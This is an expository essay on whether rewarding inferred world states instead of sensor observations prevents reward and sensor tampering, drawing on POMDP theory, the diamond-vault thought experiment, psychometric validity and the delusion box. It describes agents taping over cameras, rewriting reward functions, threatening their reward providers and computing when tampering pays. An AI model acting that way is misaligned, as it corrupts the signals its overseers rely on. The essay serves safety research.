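# Rewarding inferred world states instead of observations, examined as a question of measurement validity

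## Background on sensors, hidden states and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does, without showing it the right move. A training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the program so that its later behaviour earns higher ones. Game-playing systems, robots and language models have all been trained this way. The designer has to decide what the score depends on. It can depend on what a sensor shows, such as the picture from a camera, or on what a model infers about the world behind the sensor. Scoring the picture is simpler, but a program that can interfere with the camera may then earn a high score from a misleading picture. Some researchers have proposed scoring the inference to solve this problem. Whether that works depends partly on what makes a number a measure of something that nobody can observe directly, a question older than machine learning.

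In reinforcement learning, the program is called the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step the agent outputs an *action* (turn left, close a valve, print a word) and the environment changes in response. A *policy* is a function from whatever information the agent has to its next action. The *reward* is the number assigned to each step, and the *reward function* is the formula or program that produces it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible chance outcomes. Later rewards usually count for a little less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has the higher value.

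A large sum of rewards doesn't guarantee that the agent did the job well. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed* reward, which is the number that reaches the agent after a program has collected sensor data and run a calculation on it. Simulated training environments mostly hide the difference, because the simulator can pass the intended reward directly to the agent. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that the agent receives the right number. They expect it to fail in many important applications, because the agent and the equipment that scores it are in the same physical world. To study this failure, they built a simulator that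 stores the current reward as the difference between the positions of two blocks on the floor, so the agent can change the reward by pushing a block.

### States that no sensor shows in full

The Markov decision process, the simplest mathematical model of an agent in an environment, assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world at every step, which few machines can do. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves, and its sensor readings in a corridor sometimes resemble those from a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but unsure whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

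Their model for such cases is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The world has a state *S*, which contains everything that matters for what happens next, and each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities. The agent receives only an *observation* *O*, a sensor reading that depends on the state. The reading can be noisy, so the same state may give different readings at different times, but a fixed function *O* = *O*(*S*) is enough for most of the argument. Many states can share one reading. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door fits many places in a building, and the right action may differ from place to place. A *latent state* is a feature of the world that the agent has to infer because no reading shows it directly.

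Inferring a hidden state requires a *history*, which is the full list of observations and actions so far, and a *world model*, which predicts future observations from past observations and actions. The world model in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) consists of a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and an observation model, which gives the probability of each reading in that next state. A world model can also be a neural network that has learned to predict camera frames and contains no labelled states.

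An agent's world model and its history of observations and actions determine a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. "Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply that the agent has a mind.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how a belief state changes with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot's sensor can detect the goal but can't tell the other three squares apart. The command EAST moves the robot one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west with probability 0.1, and a move blocked by the end of the corridor leaves it in place. The robot starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each with probability 1/3, and goes EAST. Before the sensor reading arrives, the world model assigns squares one to four the probabilities 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The reading then shows that the robot is not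 at the goal, so the probability of the third square drops to zero. Dividing the other three by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second EAST and another reading that rules out the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the robot is most likely at the east end.

This is Bayes' rule. Let *b*(*s*) be the old probability of state *s*, let *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′, and let *o* be the new observation. Then

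*b*′(*s*′) = (1/*N*) · Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) if *O*(*s*′) = *o*, and *b*′(*s*′) = 0 otherwise,

where *N* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives the rule in this form, for readings that are a fixed function of the state. If the sensor is noisy, the all-or-nothing condition gives way to a weight, the probability of that reading in state *s*′.

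A properly computed belief state is sufficient in the statistical sense, meaning that once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds no information about the present state. Murphy describes exact belief states, and the best policies based on them, as wildly intractable to compute. Practical systems therefore keep only the last few observations, or use a recurrent neural network to compress the past into a vector of numbers that it carries from step to step. Everitt and colleagues also count such a vector as a belief state, which is a looser use of the term because the vector's entries are unlabeled.

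A belief state also depends on the model that computes it, which *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) lists among the limitations of the belief-state approach. Two world models given the same history can return different probabilities, so a reference to "the" belief about the world is incomplete unless it specifies the model.

### Where a reward can attach

In the textbook model, the reward function takes the state *S* as its input. Outside a simulator, nobody can build such a function, because no device measures *S* directly. A working reward function needs an input that exists in the machine. In a POMDP, that input can be the latest observation, the whole history or the belief state.

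A reward based on the latest observation is the easiest to compute and needs no world model. Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that pushes diamonds and rocks around a small grid. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. When the agent can see only the few squares next to it, the implemented reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's most recent view of the goal area. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes the general case, in which the reward is a function of observations alone. It notes that the expected reward then depends on both the states and how they produce observations, so an action that changes how states produce observations changes the reward.

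Some tasks cannot be judged from a single sensor reading. Murphy gives the example of a Minecraft agent that has to shear a sheep to get wool. A single frame may not show whether it has done so, and its designers trained a reward model that scores the last several frames against a written goal. At the extreme, the reward function takes the entire history as input. That history includes the agent's actions as well as the sensor readings, so it records both what the agent did to the sensor and what the sensor showed afterwards.

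Kaelbling and colleagues compute a belief-based reward from the belief state by multiplying the reward for each state by that state's probability and adding up the products. If the reward is 1 for a locked door and 0 for an open one, and the belief state gives "locked" a probability of 0.7, the belief-based reward is 0.7. They concede that this looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded just for believing it is in a good state. They reply that the belief state comes from a correct model of the world and its sensors, so its probabilities match the true ones and the average is the true expected reward. That assumption is fair for their purposes, because they start with a complete and correct model and use it to plan, but a model learned from data is not guaranteed to be correct.

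When the belief state is a neural network's internal vector, the designer can't average over states and needs another function, the *readout*, to turn the vector into a reward. The designer must also decide which model's belief state the readout uses. Everitt and colleagues analyse rewards based on the agent's own belief state, but a designer could instead run a separate model on the same sensor data and use its belief state.

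A belief state summarises the history, so it cannot contain more information than the history does. A history-based reward can therefore capture any task that a belief-based reward can, and the reason to use the belief state is convenience. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses belief states to prove that there is always a reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but notes that this function is often too complicated to use.

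### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, illustrates the choice of input with a now-standard thought experiment. An AI system operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each candidate plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to understand. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and its forecast would look just as good.

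A simplified version has one decision and invented numbers. The diamond starts in the vault, and an accurate camera films it through a clear lens. The agent either guards the vault or tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.9 if the agent guards it and 0.5 if the agent tapes up the photograph. With the photograph in place, the camera shows a diamond whether or not the real one is still there. The state therefore consists of where the diamond is and whether the lens is covered.

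| Diamond | Lens | Camera shows | Probability after guarding | Probability after taping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Clear | Diamond | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gone | Clear | Empty vault | 0.1 | 0 |
| In the vault | Taped | Diamond | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gone | Taped | Diamond | 0 | 0.5 |

The designer wants the diamond to be in the vault at the end. The intended reward is 1 if it is there and 0 if it is gone, whatever the picture shows, so guarding is the better action, with an expected reward of 0.9 against 0.5. An implemented reward may rank the two actions differently, depending on its input.

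### Tampering with the function, tampering with its inputs, and gaming

*Reward hacking* is the usual umbrella term for getting high reward without the intended result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats it as a synonym of "specification gaming" and divides cases by whether the designer has to revise the reward or fix a bug in the environment, though the boundary between the two is fuzzy. For a question about sensors, it is more useful to divide cases by what the agent alters.

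An agent may change the reward function itself. In the vault, it would rewrite the scoring program to always output 1. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, a term that also covers any interference with the feedback that trains the function. They point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use such a bug to set its own score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also distinguishes models that rewrite their own reward function from models that only game a specification. Choosing a better input for the reward function does not generally prevent tampering, because the original function no longer scores the agent once it has been replaced.

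An agent may instead leave the function alone and change what reaches it. This is *sensor tampering*. The taped photograph is one example, and another is a self-driving car that stops driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver and appears to be at its destination. A camera with a photograph over the lens still records whatever light arrives, so in one sense the function *O*(*S*) is unchanged, but the relation between the picture and the diamond is different. Everitt and colleagues therefore define this kind of tampering by the features of the world that matter to the task. Under their definition, it occurs when the agent pushes the relation between those features and the reading outside its intended range. The range needs some width because an agent that turns its head also changes what its camera shows.

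The agent may also exploit a badly written reward while leaving the meter accurate and the program intact. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot whose designer notices that clean offices go with heavy bleach use and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot pours it down the drain. In the vault, a reward for every arrival of a diamond would have the same flaw, since the agent could carry the diamond in and out all day.

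Usage varies, and Everitt and colleagues class sensor tampering as a kind of gaming. Some cases are also hard to classify. Placing a glass replica on the pedestal counts as sensor tampering under their definition because the picture is no longer evidence about the diamond, even though the camera is untouched and the picture is accurate. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Whether this is sensor tampering depends on whether the designer meant to allow closed eyes.

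## What it means for a reward signal to measure a world state

The vault's designer wants a diamond to stay where it is, and rewards the agent based on a picture of it. Calling the picture a measurement of the diamond implies more than that the two usually go together. Whether it is a measurement depends on what the reward number is for, and on the conditions any number must meet to measure something nobody can see.

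### Reward as the goal and reward as evidence

On the *constitutive* reading, the reward signal is the goal, so the agent does well exactly when the numbers it receives are high. This is the usual reading in reinforcement learning, where researchers commonly assume that maximising a reward signal can express any goal or purpose. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call that assumption the reward hypothesis and list it among three dogmas of the field. On the *evidential* reading, the signal is fallible evidence of some other quantity, and the agent aims to increase that quantity.

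Common learning algorithms hide the difference because they give one number two jobs. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the future reward to expect from each state *s*. After a move from *s* to *s*′ that brings reward *r*, it computes an error

δ = [*r* + *V*(*s*′)] − *V*(*s*)

and adds the error, or a fraction of it, to the old estimate. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth a reward of 1. If all the estimates start at zero, the error is 1, and the sound comes to predict reward. The number *r* corrects the estimate here, and it is also what the estimate is about.

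The mouse example comes from the philosophy paper *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which argues that different things fill the two roles in animals and people. Reward in a human being should be simple enough for an innate signal to carry, and it should also be what the person is ultimately after. If reward is the innate signal produced by food, sex and injury, then science and love are only means of getting such signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. People regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it when they reflect. If reward is instead the achievement of goals such as proving a conjecture or seeing one's children flourish, it cannot be the starting point for learning, because people acquire these goals by learning, which already requires something to aim at.

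His solution is to separate the signal from the target. The signals are innate and simple, and are evidence about a latent quantity he calls *basic value*, which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. He compares this with vision, where light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter *θ* fixes the basic value *u*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) of each step from one state to the next. The agent never observes *θ*. After each step it receives an observation *o* with probability *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*, *s*′, *θ*), uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible values of *θ*, and averages over them to decide what an action is worth. If the agent's model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading, the probabilities concentrate on the true *θ*.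 Temporal-difference learning, which does no Bayesian calculation, also reaches the right values in simple settings if the signal for each step equals that step's basic value on average. Random noise therefore does little lasting harm, but a consistent bias can keep the agent from ever learning the right values, as in de Font-Reaulx's example, where the basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

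He concludes that a rational agent of the evidential kind would not engage in *wireheading*, which originally meant stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly and now also covers the equivalent in machines. The agent would avoid it because it would be manufacturing misleading evidence about its own target. The manufactured reward would be like an optical illusion, which a viewer can discount once they know its source. However, an agent whose model does not represent this manufacturing would treat the signal as accurate.

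The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have a related account of how people learn what they value. In their example, someone tastes escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it and raises their estimate of how much they value it. Then they hear that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgust and lower the estimate. Later they reflect that they would feel disgust at eating any insect, whatever their values were, and they raise the estimate partway back. Statisticians call this explaining away. Once a known cause accounts for a signal, the signal is weaker evidence for anything else. The same applies to the photograph over the lens. A diamond in the camera's picture is good evidence of a diamond in the vault until one learns about the photograph, which would show a diamond whether or not the vault held one. Wentworth and Lorell leave open whether people have "real values" that these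 estimates could get right or wrong. If desires only shift and never converge, rewards may not be evidence of anything.

Neither reading changes a machine by itself. A designer can describe a reward as evidence, but an ordinary learning algorithm will still increase the number. The evidential reading is true of an agent only if its algorithm contains an uncertain quantity separate from the signal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes one such design, in which the agent does not perceive its reward and has to estimate it through experiments that may have drawbacks.

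The readings also don't predict what an agent will pursue after training. In an earlier essay, *Two notions of a goal*, de Font-Reaulx distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the *success metric* that training uses to judge them. He agrees with the researcher Alex Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but he thinks an agent that keeps learning needs a success metric because it has to weigh a known good option against the chance of discovering a better one. The constitutive and evidential readings differ on whether the reward signal is that metric or only evidence of it.

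### Why tampering needs something to misrepresent

Suppose the agent in the vault gets a reward of 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond. With the probabilities given earlier, guarding the vault earns 0.9 on average and taping the photograph over the lens earns 1. On the constitutive reading, taping is the better policy. On this reading the reward doesn't measure anything beyond what the camera shows, so taping the photograph over the lens is no more tampering than winning a chess game with an unusual opening.

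Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in *Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019), where he writes that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". His example is a contest between two AI systems. If the designer wants only a higher score than the rival's and does not care how the system gets it, then a system that seizes control of the score does what the designer wants.

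In practice, both readings often apply to the same number. The training algorithm uses the picture-based reward as its target, while the designer uses it as evidence about the diamond. Tampering then harms the designer, by making that evidence worthless, but not the agent. An agent of the kind de Font-Reaulx describes would be harmed too, because it would be corrupting its own evidence.

His latent quantity differs from the one in the vault, however. The parameter *θ* specifies what is valuable, which the vault's designer already knows. The designer doesn't know where the diamond is. An agent could be quite certain that diamonds in vaults are good and still be wrong about whether this vault contains one. For the designer's purpose, the signal has to be evidence about the state of the world, and psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about what that requires.

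### Three theories of validity and a taped lens

Nobody can see intelligence or anxiety, so psychologists have to ask whether a test score measures them. The traditional answer, that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, only restates the question. For some decades testers instead called a test valid to the degree that its scores correlated with a *criterion*, such as later grades. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes the resulting regress, in which the criterion also needs validating, and so does whatever validates the criterion. The vault's designer could use a nightly inspection as the criterion for the camera, but would have little need for the camera if they could inspect the vault whenever it mattered.

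Three later theories are attempts to do better. They concern psychological and educational tests, so applying them to a camera that feeds a reward function extends them beyond their original subject.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, deal with attributes that have no adequate criterion. They call such an attribute a *construct* and hold that it gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. To validate a test, researchers hypothesize that it measures the construct, derive predictions from that hypothesis and the network, and check them.

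Their example is a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If someone proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, its other correlations become relevant, such as 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt intellectual work, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. X has negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim, so we can fairly safely reject the rival idea that it measures academic ambition.

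A network for the diamond would include laws about light, weight and theft. If a technician turns the pedestal by remote control, the picture should show the stone from another side. If a photograph covers the lens, the picture won't change, and this failed prediction counts against the claim that the picture measures the diamond, but only if somebody makes the check. The photograph is consistent with a network that contains only the law "when the diamond is in the vault, the picture shows a diamond".

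The psychometrician Borsboom makes a similar objection in a dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Suppose the network defines intelligence as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. Too many attributes fit that description, and psychology has no networks detailed enough to single one out. In the vault example, the description "whatever makes the picture show a diamond" also fits too many things: the diamond, a glass replica and the photograph.

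Cronbach and Meehl also discuss a case that resembles tampering. Coaching can raise a pupil's score on a test of intellectual ability. If the coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the higher score is evidence in favor of the test's validity. If it improves only the pupil's test-taking, the test has poor validity as a measure of ability. The flaw is in the test, even though the coaching changed the pupil. By the same reasoning, a camera that can be fooled with tape is a poor measure of the diamond wherever an agent with tape can reach the camera.

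Their account of the thermometer is more encouraging for inferred rewards. People first trusted mercury because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more regular than touch. Observers agreed on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the readings had a nearly linear relation to the pressure of a gas. Kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands with heat. People came to trust the thermometer over touch, although they had first used touch to validate it. A model trained on camera pictures could likewise become a better guide to the diamond's state than any single picture, and the designer could then trust the model when it disagreed with the camera. As with the thermometer, that trust would be justified only if the model also fit facts other than the pictures used to train it.

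According to Hathcoat, the later theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane apply validity to interpretations and uses of test scores rather than to tests themselves. An interpretation or use can be more or less valid, depending on the evidence. Kane asks testers to write out the inferences that lead from a score to a conclusion or decision and to examine each one. Treating scores on a twenty-question statistics test as a record of what students learned in one course may need only modest evidence, while a more ambitious interpretation of the same scores needs much more.

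For the vault, the chain might run from the picture to the light that reached the lens, from the light to a diamond-shaped object on the pedestal, from that object to the real diamond, and from the diamond to the reward. The photograph leaves the first step intact, since the camera still records the light accurately, but breaks the inference from the light to an object on the pedestal. A glass replica breaks the inference from the object to the real diamond. On this view, the same camera can be valid for one use and invalid for another. A night guard may safely rely on it in a building where nobody has a reason to cover the lens. Using it to reward an agent that can reach the lens is invalid, even if the agent has not yet touched anything.

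In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Like most people who give tests, they don't think of validity as a matter of degree and interpretation. They require causation because correlation alone doesn't show that a test measures an attribute. In an example from Borsboom's dissertation, the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may correlate perfectly because both depend on the electrical discharge and its distance from the observer, but a device that measures the thunder does not measure the lightning.

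Under the causal theory, a camera measures the diamond if removing the diamond from the vault would change the picture. When a photograph is taped over the lens, the picture would stay the same, so the camera is not measuring the diamond, even on days when the diamond is there and the picture happens to be right. A clear camera is still valid if the diamond never moves, because the picture *would* change if the diamond went missing. Borsboom makes this point about a measuring stick and a set of rods that all have the same length. The correlation between reading and length is zero in that set, but the stick measures length as well as ever.

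Under Borsboom's theory, a camera can remain valid even after an agent tampers with it. If the agent covers the lens with a film that makes an empty pedestal look full nine times out of ten, a theft still changes the picture one time in ten, so variation in the attribute still causes variation in the outcome. Borsboom accepts such consequences. He denies that validity comes in degrees and leaves the question of how well a test measures to other parts of psychometrics. Cronbach and Meehl prefer to estimate how much of the variation in scores is due to the construct. If a test of creativity correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity and 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant to it, they square the correlations and put the share between 36 and 84 per cent. A designer whose agent maximises the score needs to know this share as well as whether the attribute causes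 the score.

*Validity and Truth*, an earlier paper by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, discusses latent variable models, which have the stricter requirement that a score depend only on the latent variable. If people with the same ability get different scores because they belong to different groups, the test is biased. The vault camera is biased in the same way because, when the diamond is gone, the picture shows an empty vault if the lens is clear and a diamond if the lens is taped. Psychologists would say that the camera lacks *measurement invariance* between the two settings. *Validity and Truth* concludes that the meaning of validity depends partly on which theory of measurement one adopts. Borsboom later withdrew that conclusion in favour of the causal theory, but the requirement is standard in latent variable models.

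### Whether a valid score shows that the construct exists

The usual evidence that a test is valid does not show that the thing it is meant to measure exists. A company may call its customer survey valid because changes that raise the survey's average also raise sales. The survey can be useful in this way without there being any single quantity of satisfaction inside each customer. In the causal theory of Borsboom and colleagues, "valid" does imply that the construct exists, but someone has to establish its existence before calling the test valid, so citing validity as the evidence would be circular.

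Statistical fit does not establish what a set of scores measures either. Borsboom shows two models of five test scores, one with a single latent variable and one with two correlated latent variables. Both predict exactly the same variances and correlations among the scores, so an investigator could not determine from any amount of such data whether the scores reflect one attribute or two.

Borsboom replies by separating validity from validation. Validity is a fact about the test, and validation is the fallible work of finding out whether that fact holds. He calls a claim of validity one of the more serious a scientist can make, and hard to prove or refute. He and his colleagues argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that anyone who uses latent variable models is committed to realism anyway. The reason, given in the dissertation, is that if a tester can be wrong in concluding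 that John is more intelligent than Jane, there must be some fact about John and Jane to be wrong about. This argument shows that users of the models have to assume realism, but not that realism is true. According to Hathcoat, Messick was content to allow useful constructs with no counterpart in reality.

The dispute makes no practical difference for the diamond, since nobody doubts that diamonds exist, but it matters more for a reward that is supposed to track "helpfulness" or "safety". It also bears on the evidential reading of reward. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man, Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and observes that one could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy, because basic value needs only to play a role in the agent's thinking. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, though, Kurt's signals would not measure holiness in that case, because something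 that doesn't exist can't cause a signal to vary.

### Reflective and formative indicators

All three theories have mostly been about scores that stand for something behind them. Some scores don't, and psychometricians mark the difference by the direction of the arrow between a construct and its indicators. A *reflective* indicator is an effect of the construct. A *formative* indicator is one of the parts that make the construct up. In the simplest linear case, a reflective indicator *x* follows

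*x* = *λξ* + *e*,

where *ξ* is the construct, *λ* is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and *e* is everything else that affects the reading. With formative indicators, the construct *η* is a weighted sum of them:

*η* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

A wall thermometer is a reflective measure because the warmth of the room makes the mercury rise. A match held under the bulb also raises the mercury, through *e*, without warming the room. Several thermometers in one room should agree because they share a cause. A game score is formative when the rules define it as ten points for each target hit plus a bonus for finishing early. The number of targets hit and the bonus need not be correlated. Hitting one more target raises the score, whatever the reason for the hit, because the score is defined as the total and does not estimate a separate quantity.

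Changing a reflective indicator directly leaves the construct where it was and makes the reading misleading, whereas changing a formative indicator changes the construct by definition. The literature on indicators is about tests and surveys, but a similar distinction applies to reward. A designer who treats the reward as the goal treats it as the total of its parts. A designer who treats it as evidence treats it as an effect of something else, and only then is there a basis for objecting to sensor tampering.

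The same number can be formative for one construct and reflective for another. A game score, for example, is the sum of the points scored and also an effect of the player's skill. Rewards often mix the two relations. In the grid world described earlier, the counts of diamonds and rocks in the goal area make up the intended reward, but the program gets each count from the agent's view of the area, which is an effect of what lies there. If the agent blocks its view of a rock, it changes a reflective indicator, whereas carrying the rock away changes the construct itself.

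### Armstrong's definition of wireheading

Armstrong looks for a definition of machine wireheading that classifies clear cases correctly. His main example is a weather-controlling AI tasked with raising air pressure. He thinks it wireheads if it rewrites its internal reward counter, alters the wire that feeds the counter, or threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire. It also wireheads if it takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. He doesn't count filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide as wireheading because, although it is a bad way to do the job, it does raise the pressure.

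One approach, which Armstrong had used himself, is to draw a causal diagram of a particular set-up and say that the agent wireheads if it changes the measured value without changing the thing being measured. He considers this correct but incomplete, because the diagram fixes in advance which variable counts as the measurement, and an agent may find a channel that the diagram leaves out, such as the people it can threaten. He rejects a broader definition, on which an agent wireheads whenever the utility it pursues differs from the true one, because it would cover almost every case of maximising a proxy in place of the real objective, a problem known as Goodhart's law or Goodhart's curse. He treats wireheading as a subset of Goodhart's curse that excludes much of it.

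His own definition assumes that the designer has some goal *G*, whether or not anyone has stated it. Wireheading occurs when the agent neglects *G* and interferes with "some narrow measurement channel" for it, so that the channel stops measuring *G*. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it is supposed to measure. A barometer, or the air just around it, is tiny compared with the atmosphere, and a photograph is small compared with everything that keeps a diamond safe in a vault.

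Armstrong admits that the boundary of wireheading is vague. If the domes around the barometers grow and merge until one dome covers the planet, the AI has raised the pressure of the whole atmosphere, and no sharp line separates that from the small domes. In the game CoastRunners, another hard case, an agent trained to maximise its score steered its boat in circles and kept hitting the same targets without finishing the race. Armstrong is inclined not to call this wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of what the game's small world contains. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if the same trick worked in a corner of a rich city-building game, where the score is supposed to reflect taxes, amenities and population.

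Under his definition, the channel stops measuring *G*, but we need a theory of validity to explain what measuring is. The causal theory of Borsboom and colleagues distinguishes the two barometer cases without appealing to size. Inside a sealed dome, changes in the outside atmosphere no longer reach the barometer, so it has stopped measuring atmospheric pressure. In an atmosphere full of carbon dioxide, the barometer still measures atmospheric pressure correctly, but pressure is no longer linked to the pleasant weather that people wanted, so it was the wrong construct from the start. A remedy for wireheading that only protected the barometers would not fix this second problem.

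### From benchmarks to training targets

AI researchers have used construct validity mostly to criticise *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks used to score what a model can do. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences. The paper reports recurring problems in how researchers define the phenomenon they want to measure, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers, and makes eight recommendations for designing better benchmarks.

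Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim someone wants to make. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is fair evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which anyone can check directly. Taken alone, it is weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert, because "mathematical reasoning" is a construct that covers more than competition problems. The wider the gap between the task and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. This is close to the view of Messick and Kane, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that Borsboom and colleagues disagree with it. *Measurement to Meaning* also follows Messick in considering consequences. The European Union's AI Act, for example, includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which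 models pose a systemic risk, and if those benchmarks fail to measure the risk, the classification gives a false sense of security.

Most of this work treats the score as a measurement of a finished model. A reward also shapes the agent, because training changes it in whatever way raises the score. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that further training guided by a poor benchmark may amount to "teaching to the test". Armstrong would not usually call that wireheading in a school, since teachers drill pupils in facts and skills anyway. An agent that can tamper with its sensors, for example by covering them with tape, has more ways to raise its score.

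Training can destroy the validity of a score, as the invented numbers in the vault example show. Suppose the designer checks the camera while the agent always guards the vault. The picture then correctly shows whether the diamond is there every time. But taping the lens earns 1 and guarding earns 0.9, so training on the picture-based reward increases the share of episodes with a taped lens.

| Share of episodes with a taped lens | Average picture-based reward | Share of episodes in which the diamond stays | Correlation between picture and diamond |
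|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 86% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 70% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 54% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% | Undefined |

The reward rises in every row while the diamond becomes less safe. In the last row the picture never varies, so the correlation is undefined. The designer's original check was sound for the agent it tested, which left the lens alone.

Validation usually compares different people or models, which creates a further difficulty. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model of differences between people does not license causal conclusions about any one person. Even if some people score higher because they are more intelligent, it does not follow that intelligence produced Einstein's answers. Height is different, because Borsboom points out that platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high library shelf just as replacing him with a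 taller man would. Differences in height within one person and between people therefore have the same effect. Researchers would have to show that this also holds for psychological attributes, and the same caution seems right for AI systems. Benchmark studies typically compare many models at one time, whereas training with a reward function changes one model over time. Evidence that a score ranks different models correctly therefore does not settle whether training one of them to score higher will improve that model.

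## The argument that belief-based rewards remove the motive to tamper

The case for belief-based rewards began as a reply to a thought experiment about agents that can edit their own observations.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, the *delusion box*, that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. The box represents any means by which an agent can change its own inputs. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program *d* for the box to run. The environment produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result, *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). At first the program copies its input, but later the agent can supply one that returns any observation.

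Their agents are modelled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis that fits its history, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful because nobody can attribute its behaviour to a lack of skill.

Suppose the observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. The agent isn't certain that the box exists, and gives it a probability *P*. If the box exists and the agent uses it, the reward is 1 at every step, so using the box is worth at least *P* per step on average. For an agent that leaves the box alone, let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if the box exists, and be generous by assuming a perfect reward of 1 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most *P* · *r̄* + (1 − *P*). Using it is better once

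*P* > *P* · *r̄* + (1 − *P*), or equivalently *P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

An agent that can earn 0.9 honestly will therefore use the box by the time it is 91 per cent sure that the box exists, and an agent that can earn only 0.5 will use it by the time it is 67 per cent sure. In practice the agent may switch sooner, because the calculation makes a generous assumption about worlds without a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as it needs to be, and they present most of their results as arguments, not full proofs.

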